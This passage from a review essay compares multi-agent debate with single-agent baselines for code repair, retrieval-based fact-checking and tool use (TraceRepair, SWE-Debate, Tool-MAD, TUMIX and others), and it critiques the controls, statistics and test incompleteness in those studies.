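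It is better to directly count the wrong answers fixed and the right answers spoiled, as Bertalanič and Fortuna did for debate and as Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, recommends for any added step. When Llama 3.2 read Mistral's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems, it corrected 32 answers and spoiled 114. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 and spoiled 10. These rates apply to one pair of models on one task, so a researcher can't measure a critic's accuracy once and reuse the result for other pairs or tasks.

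Parmar and colleagues report that their condition correctly predicts the direction of debate's effect in all nine of their task types. In at least five of those, the measured effect wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero, so predicting its direction is little evidence for the condition. They also report that, across 19 published comparisons, the condition never predicted a benefit that didn't occur. But they labelled the critic's accuracy in each comparison as high or low without measuring it, and they did so after the results had been published.

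Some of the labels are hard to defend. Du and colleagues' arithmetic debates are labeled "high" because each step can be checked by computation, but the agents had no tools for running calculations. Reflexion, also listed as a success, has one model read its failed tests and try again, which isn't a debate. The condition is useful for thinking about what a critic must get right, but these comparisons give it little independent support.

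### Debates over software

Programming suits grounded debate because a test suite can check a proposed fix, at least on the cases it covers. Tests can also catch revisions that break working programs. Reitich had a model revise 357 short Python programs that passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the model also received material written by another model, it broke 100. Rerunning the tests after each revision, and restoring the old program if they failed, would have kept all 357 passing.

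#### TraceRepair

In *From Guessing to Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) go further by showing agents what happens inside a program as it runs. Their system, TraceRepair, fixes bugs in Java programs. One bug involved a loop that should skip a given number of bytes in a file. The test output showed only that the result was 0 instead of 10. An agent that read the code without running it attributed the bug to a line that subtracts the bytes already skipped. A trace, or record of the run, showed that the first call had skipped zero bytes and the loop had stopped at once, so the program never reached that line. The right fix was to read the bytes instead when skipping stalls.

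To collect such traces, a probe agent adds logging statements to the program, and software runs it on the failing tests. Three repair agents then propose fixes. One looks for missing safety checks, another follows the wrong value back to its cause, and the third compares the code with its intended behavior. The software builds and tests each proposal and accepts any that passes. If none passes, the agents use the traces and test results to criticize each other's failed proposals, then rewrite them, for up to three rounds. If these also fail, a judge agent writes a final version.

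Wu and colleagues removed traces and debate separately on 255 bugs that each involve a single function. These are the numbers of correct fixes with DeepSeek-V3.2:

| | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|
| Without debate | 102 | 158 |
| With debate | 154 | 177 |

In TraceRepair, debate and traces each help alone, but their gains overlap. Debate added 52 fixes without traces and 19 with them. When agents wrote cleaning operations, by contrast, debate significantly beat a single agent only when combined with code and the evidence rule. One reason debate helped in TraceRepair even without traces may be that it was still partly grounded, since the agents presumably still learned whether their proposals built and passed the tests.

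The table doesn't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of extra attempts. TraceRepair can make up to 40 model calls per bug, while Wu and colleagues describe the version with traces but no debate as a single pass. Every rewrite in the debate is another chance to pass the tests. Across all 673 bugs in their main experiment, the first proposals produced 326 correct fixes, and the debate and the judge added 66. Fresh proposals from agents that never read each other's criticism would also have added some, but the experiment didn't include that control.

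Test results and repeated attempts can substantially raise an agent's solve rate without debate. In *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), a single agent solved 28.5% of its tasks without test results and 43.9% with them. Over five runs, the solve rate was 61.0%.

Wu and colleagues compared TraceRepair with ChatRepair, a method in which a single model revises its fix after reading the test failures. They used only 21 bugs, all from after their models' training data ended. GPT-3.5 alone fixed four, ChatRepair fixed eight, and TraceRepair fixed ten. The two-bug difference between TraceRepair and ChatRepair could easily be due to chance.

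Two other single-agent methods, which used traces or a debugger, produced only one and three fixes. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that an agent with runtime information also needs a way to compare competing explanations. The result is hard to reconcile with their own ablation, in which adding traces without debate raised the number of fixes from 102 to 158. However, the two experiments used different models, and Wu and colleagues had to adapt methods from elsewhere to this setting.

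When both systems used GPT-3.5 on an older set of bugs, ChatRepair fixed 114 and TraceRepair fixed 110. ChatRepair was allowed up to 500 attempts per bug and used about 467,000 tokens on each, while TraceRepair was allowed up to 40 attempts and used about 85,000 tokens. TraceRepair's clearest advantage over a single agent with tests may therefore be that it uses fewer tokens.

#### SWE-Debate

In *SWE-Debate* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), agents debate where a bug is before anyone edits the code. Software first maps which functions, classes and modules in a project depend on each other. The system uses this map to trace several chains of code through which the fault might have spread. Agents vote on the chains, propose plans for changing the code, criticize each other's plans and revise their own. Another agent combines the results into one plan, and a final agent uses it to write the fix.

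In one case, users of the web framework Django could no longer replace an automatically generated method with their own. One agent proposed changing the generated method, while another attributed the bug to the code that registers the method and overwrites the user's version. The second diagnosis was right, and the fix was to check whether the method already existed before registering it.

The agents in the SWE-Debate experiments had no test results, although Parmar and colleagues cite the paper as a success that test suites made possible. The design lets the final agent run tests after each edit, but Li and colleagues couldn't get their test environment to work and left it out of the experiments. The debaters' outside evidence was the map of the code, which reliably shows which parts refer to which but can't show what happens when the program runs.

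The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, with hidden tests that score each fix. The complete system, using DeepSeek-V3, solved 41.4%. It solved 37.2% without the debate and 31.4% without multiple chains, so drawing several chains from the map improved the result more than debating them did.

No single agent had both the same map and the same amount of computation as SWE-Debate. SWE-agent and OpenHands, two single-agent systems that work directly in the project's files and can run commands, each solved 38.8% of the issues with the same model. That is 13 fewer issues than SWE-Debate solved and eight more than it solved without debate. With 500 issues, differences this small could reverse on another run.

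#### Adversarial Review

In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), a main agent writes code, a reviewer looks for bugs in it, and a third agent checks the review for false alarms and missed bugs. The code stays unchanged while the reviewer and the third agent argue. Once they agree, the main agent revises the code, and a new review begins unless both approved at once.

Qiu and Gill compared review systems on 105 programming problems. No agent saw execution results, and the researchers used hidden tests only to score the final programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77% of the problems in one attempt and the same share with a single reviewer. A system with four reviewers that didn't talk to each other solved 82%, and Adversarial Review, in which a reviewer and a critic talk to each other, solved 87%. Qiu and Gill credit this exchange for the improvement, but they didn't match compute across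 the systems, and the difference from a single attempt is about ten problems.

The same exchange made results worse when the task was to review code. On 100 real code changes, Qiu and Gill compared the agents' comments with those of human reviewers. Adversarial Review had an F1 of 0.457, while one agent reviewing alone had 0.495. In one case, the critic had found a real bug but gave in to a confident reply that cited no code, and the final review left the bug out.

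Qiu and Gill then required the critic to mark each disagreement as backed by code or only a concern. When the critic raised a concern, the reviewer had to quote code that settled it. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods. This rule resembles the evidence rule in the data-cleaning study, and it worked without running any code because the agents could quote the code in front of them. But Qiu and Gill wrote the rule after studying failures on this benchmark and tested it on the same 100 changes, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

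The test of Adversarial Review on SWE-bench Verified comes closest to a fair comparison with a single agent. All methods ran in Claude Code, a programming tool in which agents can search files and execute commands. A single agent solved 71.6% of the issues, adding four reviewers that did not interact raised this to 72.6%, and Adversarial Review reached 75.2%. Adversarial Review used its original protocol in this test, without the rule about citing code.

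The gain of 18 issues took about 4.5 times as many tokens. Adversarial Review also required the main agent to write a plan, including the root cause and the alternatives it had rejected, and to have the plan reviewed before any editing. The single agent had no such instruction. Planning, discussion and extra computation could each explain some of the improvement. The scores also don't distinguish reviews that ran the program from reviews that only read it.

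Two cases show how the reviews helped and hurt. In the plotting library Matplotlib, clearing a chart also erased its settings for hiding labels. The single agent wrote 45 lines to restore the settings afterward. The critic in Adversarial Review traced the problem to the reset itself, which led to a 20-line fix that passed. In the astronomy library Astropy, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a related function. The issue did not involve that function, but the critic did not reject the question. The main agent made extra changes, and the fix failed tests that the single agent's shorter version had passed.

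### When the tests are incomplete

With DeepSeek-V3.2, TraceRepair produced 452 fixes that passed the tests. Two of the researchers compared each one with the developers' own fix and judged 392 to be correct, so 13% of the passing fixes were wrong. The debate had little chance to catch them, because TraceRepair stops as soon as a fix passes and the agents argue only about fixes that have failed.

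*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django. An issue required the program to pass a database password to another process, which accepts only text, so the correct fix converts the password to text first. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 fixes without the conversion passed. They would fail for a user whose password setting was a number.

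To find such gaps, Yu and colleagues had a model write tests for code that the existing tests never reached. They also had it write deliberately faulty fixes that passed the existing tests, then add tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted fixes on SWE-bench Verified, or 19.8%. The top system at the time dropped from first place to fifth as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Adversarial Review's lead of 3.6 points over a single agent was measured with the original tests, so it could shrink or grow under stronger ones.

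Stricter tests can also reject valid fixes that differ from the developers' version. Yu and colleagues looked for tests that were too specific and loosened them, but correctness is often hard to settle. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses an audit of 877 fixes that had passed. Running all the developers' tests exposed 68 as wrong. Automatically generated tests found suspicious differences from the developers' fix in 260. People examined 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51.

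Incomplete tests let through more wrong fixes as agents make more attempts. Suppose that, for a hard bug, 2% of proposals are correct and another 1% are wrong but pass the tests. With one attempt, the user gets a wrong fix 1% of the time. A system that makes up to 40 attempts, stopping at the first one that passes, accepts a fix for about 70% of such bugs. A third of those fixes are wrong, so the user gets a wrong fix about 23% of the time. A debate that runs the tests after every revision has the same problem, unless the discussion makes correct proposals more likely relative to wrong ones that pass.

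Agents can write additional tests themselves. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one agent writes tests, and another revises its fix according to the results. This raised the share of solved issues on SWE-bench Verified from 67.6% to 70.9%. Training the repair agent with feedback from the benchmark's own tests instead of generated ones raised the share from 68.3% to 72.6%, although both versions used the same generated tests in the final evaluation. Training with better tests therefore taught the agent to make better use of imperfect ones.

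## Experiments with retrieval and search

Retrieved documents make debates about factual questions more accurate. In the three main systems, debating agents scored 8 to 19 points higher with retrieved evidence than without it. Studies show less clearly whether such a debate beats a single agent with the same evidence, because most give the single agent fewer documents, fewer model calls or a different prompt.

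### One search before the debate

*Apollo's Oracle* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes an early debate system with retrieval, which a revised paper, *Learning to Break* (2023), renames MADKE. Before the debate, software sends the question to Google and to an index of Wikipedia and puts five results from each into a shared pool. Before each turn, each of the two agents picks up to three items from the pool or reports that nothing in it helps. The debate ends when a judge model finds that the agents agree, or after three rounds. Another model then writes up the answer.

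The revised paper compares single agents and debates, each with and without retrieval. These are the scores for Qwen1.5-72B, in percent, on 500 questions per set (595 for medicine):

| | One agent | One agent, retrieval | Debate | MADKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 70.6 | 76.2 | 79.6 | 87.4 |
| Search-engine questions (NQ) | 55.0 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 74.8 |
| Linked facts (HotpotQA) | 42.8 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 62.2 |
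| Linked facts (2WikiMQA) | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.4 | 35.0 |
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 59.6 | 66.8 | 51.6 | 68.6 |
| Medicine | 65.9 | 52.4 | 67.1 | 70.9 |

On the five general sets, MADKE averaged 65.6% and the single agent with retrieval averaged 59.6%. But the single agent received all the documents at once and had no step for discarding the useless ones. MADKE's prompts also include an instruction to think step by step. Adding that instruction and a worked example raised the average of the single agent without retrieval from 50.8% to 57.7%, so a difference in prompts alone could produce a six-point lead.

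With other models, the single agent sometimes scored higher than MADKE. On FEVER, GPT-3.5 scored 64.6% alone with retrieval and 61.2% in MADKE, while Qwen1.5-32B scored 66.4% alone with retrieval and 64.6% in MADKE. On NQ, MADKE's reported lead with GPT-3.5 is 30 points, which is probably an error, since the earlier version of the paper reported a lead of 3.2 points.

On the medical questions, textbook passages lowered the single agent's score by 13.5 points, and Wang and colleagues blame irrelevant results. MADKE's agents, which could leave out irrelevant passages, did slightly better than agents debating without documents. In the earlier version, Wikipedia passages alone lowered the debaters' accuracy on NQ by two points, because many were about the right subject but didn't answer the question.

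MADKE's agents can choose different evidence from the pool of retrieved items after hearing an objection. In one debate, an agent that had answered wrongly without using any evidence went back to the pool, picked one item that supported its own answer and one that supported the right answer, compared them and switched. But if the first search missed the deciding document, the agents can't retrieve it in a later round.

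### A new search in every round

*Tool-MAD*, from January 2026, lets agents search again during the debate. One agent searches an index of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. One claim they checked was about who owns the newspaper *Trinidad and Tobago Guardian*.

In the first round, each agent writes a query from the claim alone and gets three documents. For the Guardian claim, the query was about the newspaper's "ownership history" and retrieved only part of the relevant information. Each agent then explains what its documents show and ends with a verdict on whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to decide.

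Software scores each answer for faithfulness to the documents and for relevance. To measure relevance, a model writes questions that the answer would fit, and the software computes how similar they are to the original claim. The debate stops if both agents give the same verdict and both score above 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for relevance. (In the published pseudocode, the scores add up from round to round, so two rounds at 0.4 would pass the first threshold. The text describes a separate check in each round.)

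When the agents disagree, each sees the other's answer and its own last query, and either keeps the query or writes a new one. For the Guardian claim, the agents narrowed the search to the relationship between Guardian Media Limited and the conglomerate ANSA McAL. They found documents on the chain of ownership, and the final verdict was "supports". If the agents still disagree after three rounds, a judge model decides from the full record and the average scores.

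New queries clearly helped with this claim but made little difference overall. In one test, the agents had to search for the original claim in every round. Letting them rewrite their queries added 2.0 points on FEVER, 2.5 on FEVEROUS, 1.0 on AVeriTeC and nothing on FAVIQ. The test used 200 claims from each of these four fact-checking datasets, so the net gain was 11 claims out of 800. Searching three times for the same words presumably returns much the same documents, so this test comes close to comparing one search with three different ones.

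Experiments with single agents are no more conclusive. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested an agent that could request a second search when it was unsure. It got 30 of 63 AVeriTeC claims right, compared with 24 after a single search, but on claims about climate it got 31 of 55 right, compared with 33 after a single search. The second search also returned eight passages instead of three, so part of the gain on AVeriTeC may come from reading more. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a model one more search on 100 AVeriTeC claims, and no verdict changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

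Agents can also debate what to search for. In *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (2025), one agent defends the current list of queries, another proposes changes and a judge decides. The system retrieves documents only after this debate, and the agents then use them to debate the answer.

### Changing only the tools

The most useful experiment in *Tool-MAD* keeps the debate procedure the same and changes only which tools the two agents have. These are the scores for GPT-4o-mini, in percent:

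| Tools of the two agents | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVeriTeC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, none | 62.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 51.8 |
| Web, none | 60.5 | 43.0 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| Wikipedia, none | 65.5 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 58.0 | 61.1 |
| Web, web | 67.0 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 62.9 |
| Wikipedia, Wikipedia | 67.5 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 56.5 | 63.3 |
| Wikipedia, web | 73.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 71.0 |

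Giving both agents the same tool added about 11 points to the average, and giving them different tools added about eight more. When one agent already had Wikipedia, giving it to the other added only two points, as one would expect if both found much the same articles. When one agent already had web search, giving it to the other added nearly eight points, perhaps because the agents worded their searches differently and got different pages.

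The 95% intervals for the last row extend about six points either way on each set, for example from 67% to 79% on FEVER and from 56% to 69% on AVeriTeC. Differences of five or six points on a single set could therefore be due to chance. The averages are more reliable because they cover 800 claims. Treating the runs as separate samples gives the eight-point gain from mixing tools a margin of error of just under five points, so the gain is probably real.

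The gain from giving agents different tools might not come from discussion. Two agents with different tools find up to six different documents per round, while two agents with the same tool may find the same three. A single agent that reads all six would have the same evidence without any debate.

Tool-MAD's score of 62% on AVeriTeC is also less impressive than it looks. The claims come from professional fact-checkers, who choose among four verdicts (supported, refuted, not enough evidence and conflicting evidence). Pavlíček and colleagues note that about three in five of the claims are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would score about 60%. Tool-MAD's prompts also leave out "conflicting evidence" as a possible answer.

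### Where retrieval lowered accuracy

In *Tool-MAD*, a single agent with retrieval did worse on average than the same model without tools. GPT-4o-mini averaged 47.0% on the four sets by itself and 44.0% when it could search Wikipedia. Retrieval raised its score by 10 points on FAVIQ but lowered it by 13 on FEVEROUS and 9 on AVeriTeC. *Tool-MAD* attributes the errors to irrelevant or incomplete documents.

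This makes the single agent a poor baseline. On FEVEROUS it scored 24.0%, while a debate between one agent with Wikipedia and one without tools scored 57.5%. Adding a partner with no documents is unlikely to explain a 33-point gain. More likely, the single agent's prompt or search procedure suited the task badly, and the agents in the debate had better ones.

MADKE's results in the same paper depend on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 68.0%, three points below Tool-MAD. With Llama 3.3 70B, it averaged 56.5%, less than the 58.4% that Llama scored without tools or debate. Also with Llama, ungrounded debate averaged 45.9% and Tool-MAD averaged 74.0%.

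On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, MADKE scored 21.5%, ungrounded debate 22.5% and Tool-MAD 29.0%. MADKE and ungrounded debate differ by only two questions out of 200. More importantly, all three systems did worse than random guessing, which would score about 33% because PubMedQA has three possible answers (yes, no and maybe). The ranking therefore means little, and the fault probably lies in the setup, perhaps in how the software matched answers to labels.

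These comparisons lack a control in which one agent has both tools, the debaters' prompts, and as many searches and tokens as the whole debate, or in which several such agents vote without talking to each other. If such a control also scored about 71%, the discussion would have added little.

### Debates over a fixed set of documents

Another way to isolate discussion is to give every method the same documents. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Debating Truth*, did this with DebateCV, in which one agent argues that a claim is true, another argues that it is false, and a moderator decides. They tested it on 500 AVeriTeC claims with no evidence, with automatically retrieved evidence and with the evidence that human fact-checkers had used. These are the accuracies in percent with GPT-4o, except that the two debaters were the smaller GPT-4o-mini:

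| | No evidence | Retrieved | Fact-checkers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 34.4 | 52.2 | 64.2 |
| Vote of three agents | 47.6 | 54.4 | 71.2 |
| Two agents cooperating | 40.6 | 57.0 | 75.2 |
| Debate | 41.6 | 57.4 | 75.8 |

Debate scored 6.0 points below the vote when the agents had no evidence, and 3.0 to 4.6 points above it when they did. It was also cheaper, at about 2.1 cents per claim compared with 2.8. These scores are some of the better evidence that discussion helps agents use documents. But a 3.0-point lead amounts to only 15 claims, and He and colleagues didn't test whether it was significant. Assigning opposing sides seems unimportant, since two cooperating agents did almost as well.

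One example concerns the claim that the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. Some sources mentioned October 27, and a single agent concluded that the evidence conflicted. In the debate, one side argued that "confirmed" could mean the day Barrett took up the post. The moderator saw that the dates referred to two different events and correctly accepted the claim. The three voting agents also accepted it.

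The highest scores in the paper come from a moderator that He and colleagues trained on debates with known verdicts. This moderator, based on Llama 3.1 8B, reached 72.0% with retrieved evidence, while a single Llama model that was also trained reached 70.2%. The debate had an advantage in this comparison because GPT-4o-mini supplied the arguments, while the single model worked alone.

Training raised the debate's accuracy by 18.6 points with retrieved evidence and by 19.0 points with no evidence, so most of the improvement can't come from better reading of the documents. The untrained moderator too often returned the verdict that evidence conflicted, with a false-positive rate of 26.2%, and training cut that rate to 1.5%. The moderator may largely have learned how common each verdict is.

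#### Debating only when the documents disagree

Chen, Tsai and Peng (2025), in *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate*, use debate only for disputed claims. Their system searches the web for ten articles, and a model decides whether each one supports or refutes the claim. Each relevant article gets a weight from 0 to 6, with one point for each feature of a scientific report that it contains, such as an experimental setup or a list of limitations. The agreement score is

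σ = (weight of supporting articles − weight of refuting articles) / total weight.

Suppose three supporting articles have weights of 6, 5 and 4, and two refuting articles have weights of 3 and 2. Then σ = (15 − 5) / 20 = 0.5. If the absolute value of σ is at least 0.7, the system accepts the majority's verdict. Here σ is below 0.7, so two agents debate, each starting with the passages for its own side, and a judge decides.

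The table gives the F1 scores with and without the debate stage, along with those of an older method, in which one model repeatedly writes questions, retrieves evidence and reasons about it:

| | Claims | Without debate | With debate | Repeated retrieval, no debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 188 | 85.5 | 83.1 | 87.8 |
| TREC-Health | 113 | 78.3 | 81.4 | 80.6 |
| HealthFC | 327 | 74.3 | 82.4 | 81.0 |

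The debate stage improved results slightly on two sets and worsened them on SciFact, so searching repeatedly may be about as useful as arguing. The gains may not come from the arguments, because the debate stage also includes a fresh reading of the articles, in which a model extracts the passages for each side. A single model call that reads both sets of passages and gives a verdict would test this. All of these figures are the best of three runs, which makes small differences even less reliable.

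### Tests on 2026 models

Tool-MAD's main experiments used GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, both from 2024. Pavlíček and colleagues come closest to testing the same question on newer models. In their "Tribunal", two agents separately quote evidence about a claim, with one looking for problems with the claim. Software checks that the quotations are real. An auditor then reads each quotation without knowing which side it is meant to help, and fixed rules turn the auditor's readings into a verdict or an abstention. The agents don't answer each other, so the method is closer to a hearing than to multi-agent debate.

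In a first comparison, Qwen 3.5 9B played every role and could search an archive of web pages. The results are for 100 AVeriTeC claims:

| | Correct | Calls per claim | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 50 | 1 | 4,610 |
| One judge with another search | 50 | 3 | 9,533 |
| Vote over eight verdicts | 48 | 8 | 36,736 |
| Tribunal with search | 47 | 12 | 94,642 |

The Tribunal used about 20 times as many tokens as one judge and got three fewer claims right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It failed to finish 11 hearings and abstained in 31. On the 58 claims where it reached a verdict, it was right on 43 and the single judge on 32, but Pavlíček and colleagues were still using these claims to adjust the Tribunal. On 100 new claims, the Tribunal got 36 right and the judge 39. None of these methods did better than always answering "refuted", which would have been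 right on 66 claims in the first set and 60 in the second.

Pavlíček and colleagues then compared the methods without search. Every method read the fact-checkers' evidence mixed with passages about other claims. The 300 claims were more evenly split among the verdicts, so giving the same answer every time would score only 35%. One judge got 186 right, a vote of five got 196, and the Tribunal, at about the same cost as the vote, got 164. When the Tribunal served as a second opinion, replacing the judge's verdict only if it reached one of its own, the combination got 195 right, one fewer than the vote.

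Even a real quotation can be irrelevant. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the fact-checkers' evidence and left only unrelated passages, the Tribunal still reached a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The Tribunal rejected it because a passage from another story mentioned a prank website called React 365.

Documents made a larger difference than any of these procedures. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, the agent that could search twice scored 47.6% on the paper's AVeriTeC claims, while the same model scored 87.3% with the fact-checkers' evidence, so most of the room for improvement was in finding the right documents. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), search helped more when the facts were new. It raised Claude's score from 0.75 without tools to 0.85 on questions about books from before its training cutoff, and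 from 0 to 0.90 on books from after the cutoff. Requiring the agent to hand parts of the search to other agents, which divide up the work but don't debate, lowered the score on the newer books from 0.90 to 0.81 but raised the score on another topic from 0.68 to 0.73.

None of these studies uses a 2026 model to repeat Tool-MAD's comparison of tools. Newer models may search better by themselves, which would leave less for a second agent to add. They may also be better at using what a second agent finds.

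### When search finds the answer key

Search can also raise scores by letting an agent copy a published answer without weighing any evidence. The questions in public benchmarks often appear online with their answers, and AVeriTeC's claims come from published fact-checks that state a verdict.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, a different team from MADKE's, measured how often this happens on medical questions. They distinguish search results that point to a copy of the benchmark, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both question and answer. Only the last kind consistently helped. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch had the right answer in 8% of the turns in which it found such a page, and in 90% of the turns that followed. (The first figure is low partly because turns without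 any answer counted as wrong.)

Leakage varies greatly between systems. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. Valyu, another research agent, did so for none, perhaps because it draws on selected sources such as the medical database PubMed. But Valyu's leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

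Leakage can be frequent and still raise the score only slightly. Gemini scored 99% on the MedQA questions with search and 97% without it, so the leaked answers can't have added much. On MedMCQA, another set of exam questions, search raised Tongyi's accuracy from 72.5% to 87.3%, and Tongyi found the answers to about a quarter of the questions online. It still scored about 85% on the remaining questions. Most of the gain therefore seems genuine, unless the leaked questions were unusually hard to answer without search.

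Tool-MAD was also tested on MedQA, where it scored 77.0%, compared with 58.0% for ungrounded debate, but some of its answers could have been copied. Its web agent could also have found published fact-checks of the AVeriTeC claims, and the paper doesn't mention filtering them out. Leaked verdicts probably weren't common, though, because two agents with web search scored 55.5% on AVeriTeC, slightly less than two agents with only Wikipedia. If the web agents had often found published verdicts, they should have scored much higher than the Wikipedia agents.

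Leakage can also favor debate over a single agent. Suppose each search has a 10% chance of finding a page with the answer. If two agents each search once per round for three rounds, and the searches are independent, the chance that at least one search finds the answer is 47%. The debate would look better than a single agent that searches once, even if the debaters' arguments were worthless. This is another reason to give the single agent the same number of searches.

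Live search can lower scores as well. One claim in Tool-MAD's tests concerned the police chief of Fort Myers, Florida. The web agent found reports that the chief had recently died and concluded that the claim was false, but the benchmark's older label was still "true". An archive of web pages, like the one Pavlíček and colleagues used, avoids this problem if its pages date from the same time as the labels. It also lets researchers remove pages that contain the answers and give every method the same documents to search.

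## Does discussion help agents that already have tools?

When agents already have tools, discussion seems to help most if they use those tools in different ways. Copies of one agent gain little from discussion beyond what they would gain from a vote. On tasks whose steps must be done in a fixed order, teams can do much worse than one agent.

### Fifteen ways to use the same tools

In *TUMIX*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the same question to 15 agents that ran on the same model but worked differently. One answered directly, another reasoned step by step in text, and the rest wrote code, ran code, searched the web or combined these, under various instructions. Agents that could run code or search had up to five turns with their tools before they had to answer.

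In the next round, every agent read the question and all 15 answers, then wrote a new answer. From the second round on, the model judged whether the answers agreed well enough to stop. A majority vote then decided the final answer.

The main test was Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. These are the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in percent. Every method except the single direct answer used about the same number of model calls, and all of them except that one had code and search:

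| | HLE | Graduate science (GPQA) | Competition math (AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 21.6 | 84.6 | 87.3 |
| One agent revising alone | 23.5 | 84.9 | 88.3 |
| Vote, one type of agent | 28.4 | 84.9 | 94.3 |
| Discussion, one type | 29.0 | 86.1 | 95.0 |
| Discussion, three types | 30.2 | 86.6 | 95.3 |
| TUMIX, 15 types | 32.3 | 87.9 | 96.7 |

On HLE, TUMIX beat the vote by 3.9 points, or nearly 100 questions, which is unlikely to be chance. But discussion among copies of one agent beat the vote by only 0.6 points. The other 3.3 points came from using 15 types of agent instead of one. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern on HLE, with 17.9% for the vote, 18.2% for discussion among copies and 21.2% for TUMIX. (The math set has only 60 problems, so TUMIX's lead over the vote there is one or two problems.)

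The mix of agents might have helped even without discussion. Chen and colleagues report no test of this, which would have required sampling the same 15 types several times each and taking a vote. The closest baselines sampled several types of agent and combined their answers without rounds of revision. One used the five best types and scored 29.1%, and the other used the three best for each subject and scored 29.5%. Both had an unfair advantage because the researchers picked the agents using HLE results. Discussion among three types scored 30.2%, so at that level of variety it added perhaps a point. Tool-MAD's eight-point gain from giving two debaters different tools also lacks a control without discussion.

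#### What the tools contributed

Chen and colleagues also varied which tools the agents had. Each group had three types of agent, and each type answered five times per round. One group could run code but not search, another could search but not run code, and the third could do both. Their average accuracy was similar before discussion. The group with both tools was more likely to include a right answer, and its average accuracy was higher after discussion. In a separate comparison, 15 copies of an agent with both tools did better on both measures than 15 copies of an agent that answered directly without tools.

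Tools did little for agents working alone. In the first round on HLE, the direct agent scored 20.3%, the best agents with tools scored 23.0%, and the average for all 15 agents was 21.1%. The single agent in the data-cleaning study gained nothing from code.

Once the direct agent could read the others' answers, its score rose to 28.1% in the second round and 32.4% by the sixth, level with the agents that had tools. Useful results from code and search may have spread through the messages. But an agent that simply adopted the most common of 15 answers would also have improved, so the rise doesn't show that the agents weighed each other's evidence.

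These scores are useful only for comparing methods, because models have since improved a great deal. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) gives an HLE score of 46.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 without tools, and newer models may well score higher. Stronger models leave fewer questions for a group to improve on, so TUMIX's gain of 3.9 points may not carry over to them.

### Right answers that the group discards

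TUMIX's agents often found the right answer and then dropped it. The table gives their coverage (the share of questions on which at least one agent was right) and their average accuracy in each of six rounds on HLE:

| Round | Coverage | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.9% | 21.1% |
| 2 | 44.2% | 28.7% |
| 3 | 43.5% | 30.4% |
| 4 | 37.0% | 31.7% |
| 5 | 34.9% | 32.2% |
| 6 | 33.9% | 32.4% |

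Between the first and sixth rounds, average accuracy rose by 11 points while coverage fell by 18. The number of questions that at least one agent answered correctly therefore fell by about 450 out of 2,500. By the sixth round, coverage was only 1.5 points above average accuracy, so the agents had almost stopped disagreeing, and no method of choosing among their current answers could have helped much.

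On at least 65% of the questions, some agent gave the right answer in at least one round. Final accuracy was only about 34%, even in a version that sampled each agent four times in the first two rounds. So an agent had given the right answer to nearly half of the questions that the system got wrong.

Some of these right answers are lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice question with five options, 15 random guesses include the right answer more than 96% of the time. An agent that guessed correctly has no good argument that would give the others a reason to believe it. Coverage is therefore an upper limit on what better selection could achieve.

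Coverage also shows how similar the agents were. If agent i is right with probability pᵢ and all agents err independently, then

coverage = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅).

If 15 agents each had an independent 21.1% chance of answering any given question correctly, at least one would be right on about 97% of questions. The actual figure was 51.9%, so the agents mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions, despite their different tools.

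In Chen and colleagues' results, coverage fell from 51.9% to 44.2% in the first exchange of answers, so the share of questions that every agent got wrong rose from 48.1% to 55.8%. This contradicts their claim that the exchange broadened the search and made such questions rarer.

A vote and a model acting as selector both beat a random pick of the final answer in the early rounds, but all three gave similar results once the agents had converged. Using the model's confidence in its own tokens made no significant difference either. A perfect checker choosing among the first round's answers would have scored 51.9% without any discussion, but code and search rarely provide such a check on academic questions.

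Stopping earlier saves money but doesn't improve accuracy. When the model could end the discussion after two or more rounds, accuracy stayed about the same at 49% of the cost. Accuracy fell when it could stop after a single round, because the model accepted answers too soon. On GPQA, the agents' average accuracy peaked in the second round and then declined.

### Calling a tool when agents disagree

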